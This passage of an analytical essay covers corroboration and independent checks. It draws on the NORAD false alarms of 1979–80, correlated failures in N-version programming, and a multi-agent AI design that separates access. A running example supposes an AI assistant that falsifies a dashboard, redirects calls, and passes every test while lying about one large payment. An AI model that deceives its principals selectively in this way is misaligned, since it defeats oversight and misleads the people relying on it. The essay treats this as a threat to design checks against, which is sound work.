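The false alarm of November 1979 was an accidental test of this kind. False data entered at NORAD and appeared on every display that depended on NORAD, but not on the direct feeds. In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD caused another false alarm, and engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. Hart and Goldwater report that the false warning came back on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time in four days. A tester should therefore make sure that nobody will act on a planted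 value. NORAD later moved its software tests to a separate site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

A channel can pass this test and still be under an adversary's control, because the test detects only copying. The manager may count the crates himself this time, while the assistant can still rewrite his e-mail later. An adversary who recognises the planted number can also correct it in the other channels, which will then look independent.

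Another test is to ask two sources the same unexpected question and have both commit to sealed answers before either learns the other's. The finance chief could ask the manager and the delivery driver what colour the straps on the crates were. Suppose there are ten plausible colours, and two honest witnesses would agree 95% of the time. Two liars who had not conferred would agree about 10% of the time, so agreement favours honesty over separate lies by 9.5 to 1. But sealing does not stop one party from writing both answers. Those answers would always agree, so agreement does not favour honesty over this explanation (the ratio is 0.95 to 1).

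Comparing a report with raw data is often more informative, provided the data arrive by a different path. Before the June 1980 alarms, SAC's duty officer alerted the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Afterward, SAC told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds.

Raw data that show nothing are useful only if the sensor is working. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars had been operating normally in 1979, whereas in 1961 silence had been the alarming sign. NORAD constantly sent filler messages so that the other centres could tell the lines were open. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the check on the lines produced the false alarm. NORAD then changed the format.

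The different numbers that SAC and the Pentagon received also showed that the June alarms were false. The chip inserted twos at random, so the displays disagreed even though both depended on NORAD. Disagreement between two channels therefore does not prove that they have separate sources.

Repeating a test gives only limited assurance. If two channels never give the same false report in 100 tests, the true rate of joint false reports could still be nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. Even that many would not protect the finance chief from an assistant that behaves well in every test and lies only about the £3 million.

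### Programs written separately that fail together

Two channels may make the same mistakes even if they share no point that an adversary could control. Software engineers met this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

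Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that several failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the original researchers as rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

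One way this can happen is that some cases are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a separately written program fails on a given case, and let $p$ be the average of $\theta$ over all cases. If two programs fail independently on each case, the overall chance that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

Suppose each program fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of cases and never on the rest, so it fails once in 1,000 cases overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million cases, but here they do so once in 10,000. A majority vote of three programs fails about 2.8 times in 10,000 cases, compared with 10 times for a single program. The vote still helps, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected it to fail about three times in a million.

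Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Later work did not restore the assumption that versions fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare hardware works well because parts wear out independently, but design faults need not be independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

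Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes all the versions, they share that model's tendencies as well as the specification. A company that has programs written this way still has to measure how often they fail together.

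### Keeping information apart by design

A company can limit what each person or program can see and change, instead of testing for dependence afterwards. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does this for writing documents. A Composer writes a draft, a Corroborator compares it with the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The Critic has no function for retrieving the sources, so it can't look at them even if instructed to, whereas a human reviewer told not to look up an author's name could still do so.

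Across 474 projects, the Corroborator checked 733 documents and judged that 52% contained unsupported claims. Waites takes the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign of genuine quality control. The split is weak evidence of this, because a checker that decided at random would also reject about half. The study did not compare the design with a single agent that did all the work, and no independent experts graded the verdicts. All the agents used models from the Claude 4.5 family, and the system itself drafted the paper under human direction. Waites warns against extending the results to adversarial settings.

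Even if the separation works as intended, only the Corroborator can tell whether a claim matches the sources. A forged source could therefore mislead it without the Critic being able to notice, so the two agents don't provide two separate confirmations of the same fact. A trace should also include the Curator, an agent that can modify the database that stores the access-control labels.

The finance chief can apply the principle without building such a system. She can give the assistant read-only access to the stock database and the directory, and have a different administrator control its permissions. The assistant could then no longer falsify the dashboard or redirect her call by itself. This costs less than a visit, though the depot manager remains a single point of control.

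In missile warning, Hart and Goldwater similarly wanted to keep the officers who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who decide how to respond, although they found that almost nobody had formally studied the question. But separated people who cannot see each other's sources may not notice that they are relying on the same informant, as happened with Curveball. Someone who writes none of the reports should therefore be able to see the sources for all of them.

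### The cost of waiting for confirmation

Every check takes time, and checking is becoming harder. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, observe that the websites, documents and telephone voices that reporters use to verify a story can now be fabricated, so a reporter may have to establish several other facts before establishing the one in question. Usually only large, well-funded news organisations can afford the staff and tools for this.

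Satellites gave commanders 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, while early-warning radars gave only about 15, according to the National Security Archive. A commander who waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning would have lost at least ten minutes of the time available to respond.

Acting on every indication would also have been impossible. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Over roughly the same period, only four events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. No event had ever led to the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

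Repeated false alarms can make people slow to believe a real one. After the 1979 incident, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency" about handling false alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An adversary could send such data deliberately, so that the staff would still be looking for a faulty chip when the missiles appeared.

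A rule that requires corroboration also gives an adversary a way to suppress a true warning. Suppose there are $n$ separately controlled channels and people act only when $k$ of them report danger. An adversary needs to control $k$ channels to invent a danger and $n-k+1$ to hide a real one. With five channels, raising $k$ from 2 to 4 increases the number needed to invent a danger from two to four, but reduces the number needed to hide one from four to two.

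| Reports required | Channels needed to invent a danger | Channels needed to hide one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to $n+1$, so a stricter rule that makes invention harder also makes concealment easier. The only way to make one harder without making the other easier is to add a separately controlled channel.

Decision-makers can often avoid choosing a single rule by taking a reversible step on weak evidence and requiring stronger evidence before an irreversible one. SAC did this in June 1980, when its crews started their engines on an unconfirmed warning but stayed on the ground. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because sending the bombers to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. Likewise, a single clerk's warning to the finance chief that the crates are empty should be enough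 to hold the payment for a day, but not to accuse the supplier of fraud.

A step is reversible only if other people's reactions to it are reversible too. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, which the Americans would then see. An official would not rule this out. If a company stops paying a small supplier for a week, the supplier may go bankrupt.

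The finance chief can estimate whether another check is worth its cost. Suppose that after the four reports she still thinks there is a 1% chance that the machines are missing, and that a visit costs £1,000 and would reveal nine such frauds out of ten. On a payment of £3 million, the visit would save £27,000 on average. If the bank could recover 95% of the money in the week after payment, the visit would save only £1,350 and would barely be worth making. On a final payment of £10,000, it would save £90 even if the bank could recover nothing, so she should skip it.

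An adversary who knows this rule will send 300 invoices for £10,000 each. The person checking the invoices should therefore add up related payments before deciding how thoroughly to check them, and occasionally send someone to check a small delivery she picks at random.
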